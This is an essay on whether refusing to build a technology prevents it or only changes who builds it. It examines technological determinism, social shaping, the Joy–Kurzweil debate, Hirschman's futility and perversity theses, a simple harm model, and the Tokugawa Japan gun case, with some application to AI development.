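# Does refusing a transformative technology prevent it, or only change who shapes it?

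## Technological determinism, social shaping and the kinds of refusal

People who decline to build, fund, sell or permit a dangerous technology often hear that someone else will build it anyway. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the Second World War. In an open letter that *The Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947, Wiener refused because he did not want his ideas to help anyone bomb defenceless people. He added that the researcher was free to ask the government body that owned the paper.

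The usual reply to a refusal of this sort is that it changes nothing, because other engineers will build the missiles, perhaps engineers with fewer scruples. Whether the reply is right depends partly on the case and partly on the more general question of how far human choices decide what technologies exist and what they do. Historians and sociologists have argued over that question since at least the 1920s, and the two main positions are called technological determinism and social shaping.

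### The two claims in technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that human choices barely alter how technology develops, and that this development drives social change. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* traces the term to the economist Thorstein Veblen. Hard determinists regard technology as an independent force that nobody controls. Soft determinists agree that it has large effects on society but think people have some say in what those effects are. The best-known slogan for the hard view is Karl Marx's line that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist.

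The definition joins two claims, and a person can hold either without the other. One is a theory of technology, which holds that technology changes by itself, following science or some logic of its own. The other is a theory of society, which holds that technology determines how people live once it arrives. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman draw this distinction in their *Introductory essay* (1999) to a collection on social shaping.

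MacKenzie and Wajcman think the theory of society is partly true but much too simple. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. A rider with stirrups could strike hard without falling off, so mounted warriors became far more effective in battle. They were also expensive to train and equip, and White held that feudalism arose to support them. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England, and even among the Franks other conditions were needed, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the theory of technology more firmly, partly because it "promotes a passive attitude to technological change". People who believe it ask how to adapt to technology and stop asking how to shape it.

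The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), also considered the two claims separately. On the path of technology he came close to hard determinism. He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because the technical conquest of nature has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". As evidence, he argued that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances are small steps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades ahead. He explained the pattern by the limits on what any age can make. A useful steam engine required knowledge of how steam behaves and large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the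 cylinder. Other industries also had to be able to adapt their products, which took a slow accumulation of capital.

Heilbroner did not regard any of this as proof, and he knew of no empirical studies on the question. The simultaneous discoveries matter most for refusal, because one inventor's withdrawal has little effect if several others are about to invent the same thing. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that inventions that appear to be the same turn out, on closer inspection, to differ in important ways.

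Heilbroner's claim is also weaker than the reply to Wiener requires. A fixed order of development means that no society reaches nuclear power before it has mastered electricity. It does not mean that every society with electricity will go on to develop nuclear power, or determine when one will. Heilbroner limited the claim to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology". For a technology's arrival to be certain, something else has to drive societies towards it, such as military and economic rivalry that rewards those who adopt it and weakens those who do not.

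Heilbroner was more cautious about the claim that technology drives society. He thought a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Late medieval craftsmen could work at home and vary their hours, whereas the steam-powered factory needed workers on site at fixed times. He was reluctant to say much about technology's effects beyond the workplace. The Soviet Union called itself socialist, though its technical base was much like that of old-fashioned capitalism. Heilbroner therefore thought Marx would have been nearer the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

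Heilbroner also accepted that society influences where technology advances. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but didn't catch on in either country because they lacked government interest or a market. They succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high labour costs and no guild traditions. Heilbroner concluded that determinism was a problem of a particular historical period, when markets and science produce new technology quickly but the agencies that might guide it are still rudimentary. If he was right, "someone else will do it" is a good prediction where public control is weak, but becomes less reliable as that control strengthens.

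The reply to Wiener is an unusual combination of determinism about the path of technology and a rejection of determinism about society. People who make this reply say that others will build the missiles anyway. If they add that those others will be less careful, with worse results, they accept that the results depend on who builds the missiles.

### Social shaping and the bicycle

Social shaping is the view that choices, interests and institutions decide which technologies people build and what form these take. The standard example is the late nineteenth-century bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Several designs were competing at the time. The high-wheeled "Ordinary" suited "young men of means and nerve", who wanted it for sport. Convention restricted women to tricycles, but manufacturers soon saw women as future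 customers and designed for them.

The air tyre shows how such groups affected the design. Dunlop and other supporters offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists on high wheels did not consider vibration a problem. Most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. Then it appeared on a racing bicycle and outpaced every rival, and the sporting cyclists and the public accepted it as a way to go fast. Pinch and Bijker stress that speed was not the natural test, since one could argue that other qualities matter more in a bicycle, or that a race track is a poor guide to ordinary roads. The historian Thomas Hughes, in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), concludes from the case that there was no one best bicycle, and that the relative power of the groups determined its technical features.

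The bicycle's history is good evidence that people can shape a technology's form, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent the technology altogether. If other riders had had more influence in the 1880s, the standard bicycle might have looked different, but nothing in the history suggests that there would have been no bicycle. Opponents threw stones at riders and thrust sticks into their wheels, yet the bicycle still spread.

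Social shaping is now the dominant view among specialists, but it has had little influence on anyone else. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary observes that American politicians and computer scientists alike describe AI as a force acting on society from outside. He revives the political theorist Langdon Winner's complaint, made some 25 years earlier, that theories of social shaping are useful for reconstructing past choices but "seem distinctly impotent" for matters that are still open. The complaint has some force, because a historian can show that a design might have been different without showing that any particular person could have made it so.

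### Momentum and the dilemma of control

Hughes's idea of technological momentum allows both views to be right at different times. He introduced it in his history of electric power, *Networks of Power* (1983), as Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) recounts. The idea is that successful technological systems become entrenched as they grow, and so harder to change. The Society Pages attributes this resistance to physical and psychological commitments, as people invest money in factories and emotion in careers, accumulate equipment and form habits. The car, for example, led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport, and Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* points out that a return to buses and trolleys is no longer practical because the dense old cities they served well are gone. Momentum makes the timing of a refusal important,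 because few people depend on a young system, while an old one has suppliers, employees and customers who all have reason to fill the gap when one party leaves.

Refusing early has its own difficulty, which David Collingridge called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, control "has become costly and slow". Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing corrigible technologies, meaning those in which people can correct mistakes later. A system of many small units, for instance, leaves more options than a few very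 large and specialised plants. Early refusers have little evidence with which to persuade others to stop, while late refusers have the evidence but face people whose livelihoods depend on carrying on. The dilemma matters less for technologies whose purpose is to harm, such as guided missiles, because refusers like Wiener can know the harm in advance.

### Who refuses, what they refuse and on what terms

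How easily someone else can take over the work depends partly on who refuses it. A person can withhold labour and knowledge. A company can also withhold money, equipment and a finished product, although its staff may leave for a rival. A state can forbid the work within its borders and, where it is the main customer, remove much of the demand, but it has no direct authority over laboratories abroad. When a group of states refuses, the work can continue in fewer places, and much then depends on the states outside the group.

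Refusals also differ in whether they apply to research, development, deployment or sale. Refusing research leaves knowledge undiscovered, at least for a time, and the refuser must usually decide before anyone can be sure where the knowledge would lead. Refusing development leaves a known principle without a working device. Refusing deployment leaves a working device unused, but the refuser or a successor can quickly reverse that decision. Refusing sale keeps the device from certain buyers, though the maker may go on using it. A state or company can refuse at one of these stages and continue at another, for example by paying for research on a weapon it has promised not to deploy. Wiener declined to pass on research he had already finished, so the knowledge still existed after his refusal.

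Refusals also differ in their terms. A unilateral refusal holds whatever others do, while a conditional refusal lasts only if others follow. A refusal is collective when several parties refuse together, usually under an agreement. Many collective refusals are made up of conditional ones. Each party stops because the others have stopped and may resume if they resume, so each needs a way to see what the others are doing. A party that refuses unilaterally does not need to monitor others, but it also gives its rivals no reward for stopping. Any of these kinds of refusal becomes restraint when those refusing keep it up over time.

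### Four outcomes of a refusal

What follows a refusal can take four forms:

- Prevention: nobody builds or uses the technology, although somebody would have done so without the refusal.
- Delay: the technology arrives later than it otherwise would have.
- Displacement: the refused work shifts to other people, companies or countries.
- Change of form: the technology arrives, but with a different design, a different use or different rules around it.

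Each of these involves a comparison with what would have happened if nobody had refused, which nobody can observe directly. If a project was going to fail anyway, a refusal to continue it will look like prevention. Whether a refusal counts as prevention or delay also depends on when one looks, since a technology that has been absent for thirty years could still be built.

The outcomes can also occur together. Displacement often delays the technology somewhat, because the new builders have to hire people and learn the work, and it may change the technology's form if they have different aims. The reply to Wiener amounts to a forecast of displacement with little delay and, in its harsher version, a change of form for the worse.

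Collingridge's dilemma gives even people who wanted prevention a reason to value delay, since they could use the time to learn about a technology before much depends on it. But they will not learn just by waiting. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects of a new technology become evident only as people put it into products, deploy it and scale it up. A delay is therefore most useful when somebody uses it for research on the risks or for trials small enough to abandon.

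## The argument that refusal only changes who builds

The modern version of the reply to Wiener goes back to a 2000 argument between two American technologists, Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind and wrote forecasts about intelligent machines. A conversation with him first alarmed Joy.

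### Joy's call for relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics pose a danger that earlier weapons didn't, because their products could copy themselves. An engineered organism or a tiny machine could multiply out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected many more people to be able to cause a disaster, because knowledge alone might be enough to use the new technologies, while building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information.

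Joy considered moving humanity into space and building defensive shields, but he objected that most people would stay behind on Earth and that the shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This is refusal at the research stage, and Joy mainly wanted it to be collective. He thought inspectors could verify it, though less easily than with nuclear weapons, because companies were developing the new technologies for sale and forbidden work would look much like legitimate work.

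His main precedent, however, was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. According to Joy, the Americans realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. A country that gives the reply to Wiener, "someone else will do it anyway", assumes that the others can manage without its help, whereas the Americans worried that their own work would help others build the weapons.

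Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's fears and wrote that he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he disagreed with Joy's remedy, arguing that giving up whole fields would drive them underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise. He also didn't think anyone could halt nanotechnology, because it resulted from a long trend towards smaller devices and many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons. He called relinquishing technological progress "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations, and asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments.

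Kurzweil was willing to accept narrow refusals, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline, proposed by the nanotechnology organisation the Foresight Institute, against developing devices that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-replicating devices that carry their own instructions. Devices would instead have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, so that somebody could cut them off. Joy and Kurzweil therefore disagreed mainly about how much to refuse. A narrow refusal is probably easier to sustain, because researchers who can continue working in the rest of their field have less reason to take the forbidden part elsewhere.

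The weakest part of Kurzweil's reply is the claim that work would continue underground "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". Secret researchers would escape the regulators, but they would also lose public grants, open journals, large laboratories and most of their customers, so they would probably get less done. Joy's own account of the danger partly supports Kurzweil, because if knowledge is all that anyone needs, a hidden laboratory loses little by being hidden. But that is also an argument against open research, which supplies the knowledge.

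### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

Kurzweil's objections follow a much older pattern. For his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of arguments against social and political reform and found three that recurred. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture based on an early version of the book, he named them the futility, perversity and jeopardy theses. The futility thesis holds that a reform will fail to "make a dent" (Hirschman 1991, quoted in *Reactionary rhetoric*). The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The jeopardy thesis holds that a reform is not worth making because it endangers something valuable that people already have.

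"Someone else will build it anyway" is a futility thesis, and adding that they will be less careful makes it a perversity thesis. Kurzweil used both. His point about cancer patients resembles the jeopardy thesis, though most of the treatments he had in mind did not yet exist. The philosopher Max More, who also answered Joy, combined futility with jeopardy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and said it would in practice bring authoritarian control and still fail.

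The futility claim, that refusing makes no difference, and the perversity claim, that it makes things worse, support different conclusions, though people often run them together. If refusing makes no difference, then neither does taking part, and the refuser may as well stay out. The political theorist John Dunn argued in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991) that "no important consequences" is a much weaker reason against an action than the certainty of bad ones. A former canvasser for Amnesty International gives an example in *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013). Some householders declined to sign a petition for a political prisoner because it couldn't make a difference. But if signing and not signing were equally futile, the canvasser asks, why choose not to sign? Anyone who argues that a refuser ought to join in therefore has to show that refusing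 makes things worse.

Hirschman thought it was difficult to claim both that a reform will have no effect and that it will have the opposite of its intended effect. *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* recounts the book's example of the welfare state. Some critics said that payments encouraged the poor to stay out of work, while others said that the money ended up with the middle class. Money that never reaches the poor can hardly change how they behave. The argument against refusing a technology avoids this contradiction because its two claims are about different things. People who make it claim that refusal is futile, because the technology will arrive anyway, and perverse, because someone else will build it less well.

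Hirschman also doubted that perverse effects are common. More often, he argued, a side effect reduces the benefit of a policy but leaves "some positive margin". Compulsory seatbelts may cause some accidents by making some drivers less careful, but they are unlikely to raise total deaths. Similarly, when some people refuse to build a technology, others may take up part of the work while the total still falls. According to most local accounts, Colombia's 1936 land reform law had backfired completely because landowners responded by evicting their tenants. Hirschman had once gone through the record himself and concluded that these accounts maligned the law, which had done a fair amount of good.

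None of this refutes the argument that refusal only changes who builds. Perverse effects do happen. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), a later article on the three theses, concludes that evidence sometimes supports the theses, though they are often speculation. Hirschman was optimistic partly because governments make most policy in small, repeated steps, so they can notice a perverse effect and correct it. But if a refusal lets a reckless rival build something catastrophic, there may be no chance to correct it.

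### The five premises

Sam Altman made a short version of this argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, several months before they helped to found the AI company OpenAI. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and his answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

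Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build the technology whatever the refuser does (the arrival premise).
2. Others will take up the work that the refuser declines.
3. The outcome depends on who builds the technology (the shaping premise).
4. The refuser would build it better than those others would.
5. Joining does not add enough harm to cancel that gain.

The conclusion that the refuser should take part also depends on the moral premise that one should join if joining does less harm. People who consider some kinds of work wrong in themselves will not accept that premise.

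The arrival premise can be true without the claim that others will take up the refused work, and vice versa, though the two are easy to conflate. Suppose ten laboratories are already working at full capacity on a technology and an eleventh decides not to start. The technology may well arrive, but nobody replaces the eleventh laboratory's work, because the other ten have no capacity to spare. Conversely, a company may fill an engineer's post within a week of a resignation, and the project may still fail because the design doesn't work.

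A person can believe that it matters who builds a technology and still doubt that the refuser would build it better. In his email, Altman names a company he did not want to be first, but he gives no reason to think that a new company would do better. Refusers may overestimate how careful they would be, and they may not control what happens after they join. For example, an engineer who takes a job to make a weapon safer may have managers who want to cut its cost. Newcomers can also frighten existing builders into hurrying, and the resulting harm may outweigh the good the newcomers do.

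In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reports the worry that campaigns for slower progress would mostly restrain the United States and the most careful companies, so that reckless developers would build advanced AI first. Others use the same reasoning against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can make itself secure by dismantling safety oversight in order to dominate AI. He objects that a race without safeguards endangers everyone in it. The argument also undermines itself if a country has to drop its safeguards to stay ahead, because those safeguards were part of what was supposed to make it the better builder.

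### Fixed arrival and open form

Like the reply to Wiener, the argument rests on the premise that the technology will arrive but people can still shape it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the progress of AI "inexorable" but says people can change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the way they introduce them to society. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he writes. In 2000, Kurzweil had similarly called nanotechnology "inevitable" and ended by saying that the story of the 21st century "has not yet been written".

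If nobody can alter the form a technology takes, a careful builder can't alter it either. Hirschman noticed that claims about inevitable progress, like conservative claims about futility, imply that people's actions make no difference that matters. In a passage of his book that *Reactionary and Progressive Laws in the Economic and Social Sciences* reproduces, he calls the belief that all societies must climb through the same stages "a close relative" of the futility thesis. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept this implication in *The future of AI is already written*. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever anyone chooses, and they recommend joining because they want the benefits sooner.

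Anyone who accepts that people can change a technology's form has to explain why they can't also change whether and when it arrives. People steer a technology with money, skilled staff, laws and public pressure, and they can slow it down the same way. A company that holds back a product for six months of safety tests changes both its form and its release date. Amodei's own list includes the order in which people build things, which is a matter of timing because building one thing earlier usually means building another later.

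A technology arrives if any one of its builders succeeds, but its form may depend heavily on who succeeds first. If ten equally capable groups each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent. If one group withdraws, that chance falls only to 99.8 per cent. But each group has about a one in ten chance of being first, and so perhaps of setting the pattern for the rest. One group can therefore have far more influence over a technology's form than over whether it arrives, as the history of the bicycle suggests.

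The answer depends on whether the groups are independent. If one group's withdrawal persuades five others to stop, the chance of success falls to about 94 per cent. If all ten rely on one supplier or one government grant, a refusal by that supplier or government could stop them all. Even when the technology is nearly certain to arrive, it will usually arrive later if fewer groups work on it. The claim that a technology will arrive regardless, but that its form is still open, is therefore most plausible for a small participant in a crowded field. It is much less plausible for a government, a major funder or the only company that makes an essential part.

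### A simple model

A small model, meant only as an illustration, makes it possible to put the premises on one scale. Suppose the refuser is deciding about one unit of work, such as a year of research by one laboratory. Let h_R be the harm that the unit does if the refuser carries it out, and h_S the harm if a substitute does. The replacement rate, *r*, is the number of units that others take on to fill the gap after a refusal. The extra work that others do because the refuser has joined, perhaps to avoid falling behind, is *a*. Work that others would do in either case is the same on both sides and drops out. Then:

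- Harm if the refuser joins: h_R + a × h_S
- Harm if the refuser stays out: r × h_S

Refusing does less harm than taking part when r × h_S is less than h_R + a × h_S. Dividing both sides by h_S gives the break-even replacement rate, h_R/h_S + a. Above that rate, refusing does more harm.

If the refuser is twice as careful as the substitute (h_R = 1, h_S = 2) and joining causes a tenth of a unit of extra work (a = 0.1), the break-even rate is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

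| Replacement rate | Harm if the refuser stays out | Harm if the refuser joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Hirschman's categories correspond to different ranges of the rate. Above 0.6, refusal is perverse because it increases harm, and below 0.6 it reduces harm. Refusal is futile only at exactly 0.6, where the harm is the same either way. People who say "someone else will do it" usually seem to assume a rate of 1, but showing that others will do some of the work does not show that they will do all of it. Grace suspects that people thinking about AI risk generally treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited. The rate can also be negative, when a refusal leads others to stop as well, and then refusing is better however skilled the refuser is.

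The argument for joining holds only if the refuser is much more careful than the substitute and the replacement rate is high. If the refuser is only a tenth less harmful than the substitute (h_R = 1.8), the break-even rate rises to 1.0, and joining has no advantage even if others replace all of the work. The break-even rate is also 1.0 if the refuser is twice as careful but joining provokes half a unit of extra work instead of a tenth. If the refuser is no better than the substitute, the rate is 1.1, and refusing does less harm even at full replacement.

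Only the difference between *r* and *a* affects the comparison. A researcher who compares everything others do after a refusal with everything they do when the refuser joins has already measured that difference, so adding *a* to the break-even rate would count the same work twice.

### Benefits, delay and one-off technologies

The model includes harms but not benefits, which were a large part of Kurzweil's case. Suppose each unit of work also brings benefits worth 0.5, whoever does it. At a replacement rate of 0.5, refusing then leads to a net harm of 0.75 and joining to 0.65, so joining becomes the better choice instead of refusing. The break-even replacement rate falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. Including benefits may make little difference for a weapon with few peaceful uses, but for a medical technology it could change which choice is better.

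The model also leaves out delay. It counts refused work as fully replaced whether others take a day or ten years to do it. Grace objects to the tendency to treat any temporary pause as worthless. A ten-year delay would give people time to study the risks, but it would also postpone the benefits, and a careful builder who waits may lose a lead over careless ones.

Finally, some harms do not grow with the amount of work. One self-replicating organism of the kind Joy feared could do most of the damage, and a second would add little. The risk from such technologies depends on whether and when they arrive rather than on how much work is done. Suppose that if the refuser stays out, the technology has a 90 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, and that a substitute's version has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 18 per cent. If the refuser joins, the chance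 of arrival rises to 95 per cent, but the refuser may finish first and build more safely. That might lower the average chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent and the overall risk to about 14 per cent, so joining is safer. But if staying out would cut the chance of arrival to 60 per cent, because others also refused or because the refuser had skills the remaining builders lacked, the overall risk would be 12 per cent and refusing would be safer.

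## Would the technology arrive anyway?

In that example, the safer choice depended on how much one refusal lowered the chance that the technology would arrive. People who accept the arrival premise think a refusal hardly lowers it. Their oldest evidence is that inventors are rarely indispensable.

### Simultaneous invention and convergence

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both devised, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both worked out. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person need a special explanation.

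In a 2025 essay arguing that transformative technologies would arrive anyway, Barnett and colleagues add cases of near-simultaneous invention from engineering. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed nearly identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April.

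In pairs like these, the gap between the first and second inventor is roughly how long a lone refusal by the first would have delayed the technology. For the telephone, the gap was perhaps a few hours. For the jet engine, it was a month between first runs but closer to two years between first flights, since von Ohain's engine flew in 1939 and Whittle's in 1941.

Societies that develop separately also arrive at similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet both peoples had irrigation, rectangular street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare technology to a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, and argue that people discover this tree rather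 than design it. They also argue that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

### The completion conjecture and Kelly's survey of bans

The most general form of the arrival premise is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture covers capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, rather than particular machines, and it sets no dates. Bostrom notes that it could be false in two ways. Some capability might be too difficult however long people tried, or people might be able to develop one and never do so,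 even while other research went on. The second possibility is permanent restraint, so anyone who thinks restraint can last will reject the conjecture, and it provides no independent reason to believe the arrival premise.

For his book *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, worked with a researcher to collect official bans on particular technologies over the past thousand years. They found about forty bans by nations, religious groups and whole cultures, not counting technologies that people had merely ignored. Most of the bans did not last, and the more recent ones tended to be shorter. Kelly concluded that a ban postpones a technology but does not stop it.

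He also claimed that no kind of technology has ever died out worldwide. *Technically Lost*, an essay in a series by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, gives some of Kelly's examples: Burma is full of oxcarts, and hand spinning is thriving in Bolivia. But a technology can survive and still be rarely used, as hand spinning is now that machines spin nearly all the world's yarn. Confining a technology to a few places prevents most of the harm it could do, unless it can copy itself like the organisms Joy feared.

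More seriously, Kelly's survey leaves out projects that people quietly dropped at the research stage, where refusal would have had the best chance of working. Authorities usually ban things that people already make or badly want to make, so a list of bans misses these projects.

### The Mechanize essay and its concessions

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In their essay, they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and argue that any barriers people put up "only delay the inevitable". They narrow this claim considerably when they answer two apparent counterexamples.

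The first possible counterexample is nuclear power, which the United States came close to ending. They reply that a technology is easy to restrain when substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price, and coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power can all heat a home. They think the proper test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them. The second is human cloning, which they accept "appears to be a genuine counterexample". But cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country any competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They think its absence so far shows little about technologies that give an immediate advantage.

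The remaining claim is that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They think AI is such a technology, because a machine could in principle perform any task and a nation that declined to use it would fall far behind. They also expect systems that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them. Someone still has to be in the room to use a better vacuum cleaner, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

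Their historical examples are weaker than this argument. Catholic monarchies allowed printing but tried to control what people printed through licensing and censorship, and they still failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century while using the machines itself, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. The American government restricted encryption in the 1990s but intended to keep using it. These cases show that it is hard to keep an existing technology from other people. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when those who could be the first to build a technology decide not to.

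The essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable", so its authors have a commercial interest in persuading talented people that refusal is pointless. That interest is a reason to check the examples, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How rivalry rewards adopters

A pattern in history is more convincing with a mechanism behind it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one, which he later explained in plain terms in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The mechanism is competitive selection through military and economic rivalry, and it works roughly like this:

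1. A new technology appears, and each society is free to ignore it.
2. One society uses it in a way that makes it richer or better armed.
3. That society can now outproduce, outbid or threaten its neighbours.
4. The neighbours adopt the technology too, or lose land, trade and people to those who have.

After enough rounds of competition, nearly every surviving society uses the technology, even if most would have preferred to live without it. Historians of technology used to argue against determinism by saying that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "military–economic competition" then "forces us through".

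Dafoe argues that the process need not be slow even though wars are rare, because people anticipate it. Governments imagine losing a future war and change course before anyone attacks, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes. He also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on electricity in Britain, where small local power stations suited the country's preference for local government. They lasted until a wartime crisis made their extra cost unaffordable.

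On this account, determinism holds better over large areas and long periods than for single decisions. A historian who studies one design office for five years will see people arguing and choosing, while one who compares continents over five centuries will see similar technologies nearly everywhere. Dafoe thinks both observations are correct, and that sociologists of technology were wrong to dismiss the larger pattern because they could not see it in studies of single workplaces.

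The mechanism only partly supports the arrival premise. It explains why others copy a technology that already exists. Rivalry can also push people to invent something first, but only if they expect the invention to work and benefit them. Rivalry also favours technologies that strengthen their users. A technology that is as likely to destroy its owner as the owner's enemies gives no such advantage, at least to an owner who understands the danger. In his thesis, Dafoe allowed for a further layer of selection, in which societies that beat their rivals may still fail because they ruin their environment.

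### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe looked for a society that had resisted the pressures of rivalry, and he chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. Japanese armies had used guns heavily in the civil wars before Tokugawa rule. In his account, the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again the next year, he said he would bring more. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes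 that Japan's choice lasted only as long as the West chose not to interfere.

This resembles the story that Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth, made famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), though he drew a more hopeful lesson, that people can control technology. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, questioned whether an unusual case from a long peace, in a feudal society closed to outsiders, could support such a broad conclusion.

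The larger problem is that the Japanese did not give up the gun. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s because it does not fit the archives. The "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered villagers to hand in firearms along with other weapons, but in practice it mostly targeted swords, which distinguished warriors from everyone else. Officials let villagers keep guns to shoot boar, deer and other pests. Later surveys found that villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number had risen to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. The shogunate also kept guns available for war. It required the lord of Mibu to store 80 in case it needed them.

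Japanese gun production fell once the civil wars were over, and Japan's weapons changed little while Western ones improved a great deal. This fits Dafoe's theory well. A country with no dangerous neighbours and no civil war has little reason to improve its artillery, and the pressure to do so returned with the foreign ships. But this was neglect, so neither Perrin nor Dafoe can use it as an example of a state deliberately abandoning a technology. It does show that competitive selection can take a long time, since more than two centuries passed between the last serious fighting in the 1630s and Perry's arrival.

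### Replaceable inventors and replaceable societies

Simultaneous invention shows that particular inventors are replaceable, but it doesn't show that societies have no choice. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, applied to the same patent office and hoped to sell to the same customers. Whittle and von Ohain worked in countries that were both rearming. When two people with the same training, equipment and prospective buyers reach the same result, the obvious explanation is those shared conditions, which governments, funders and customers can change. Bell would still have invented his telephone if only Gray had lost interest, but both men might have worked on something else if no one had been willing to pay for telephones or grant patents on them.

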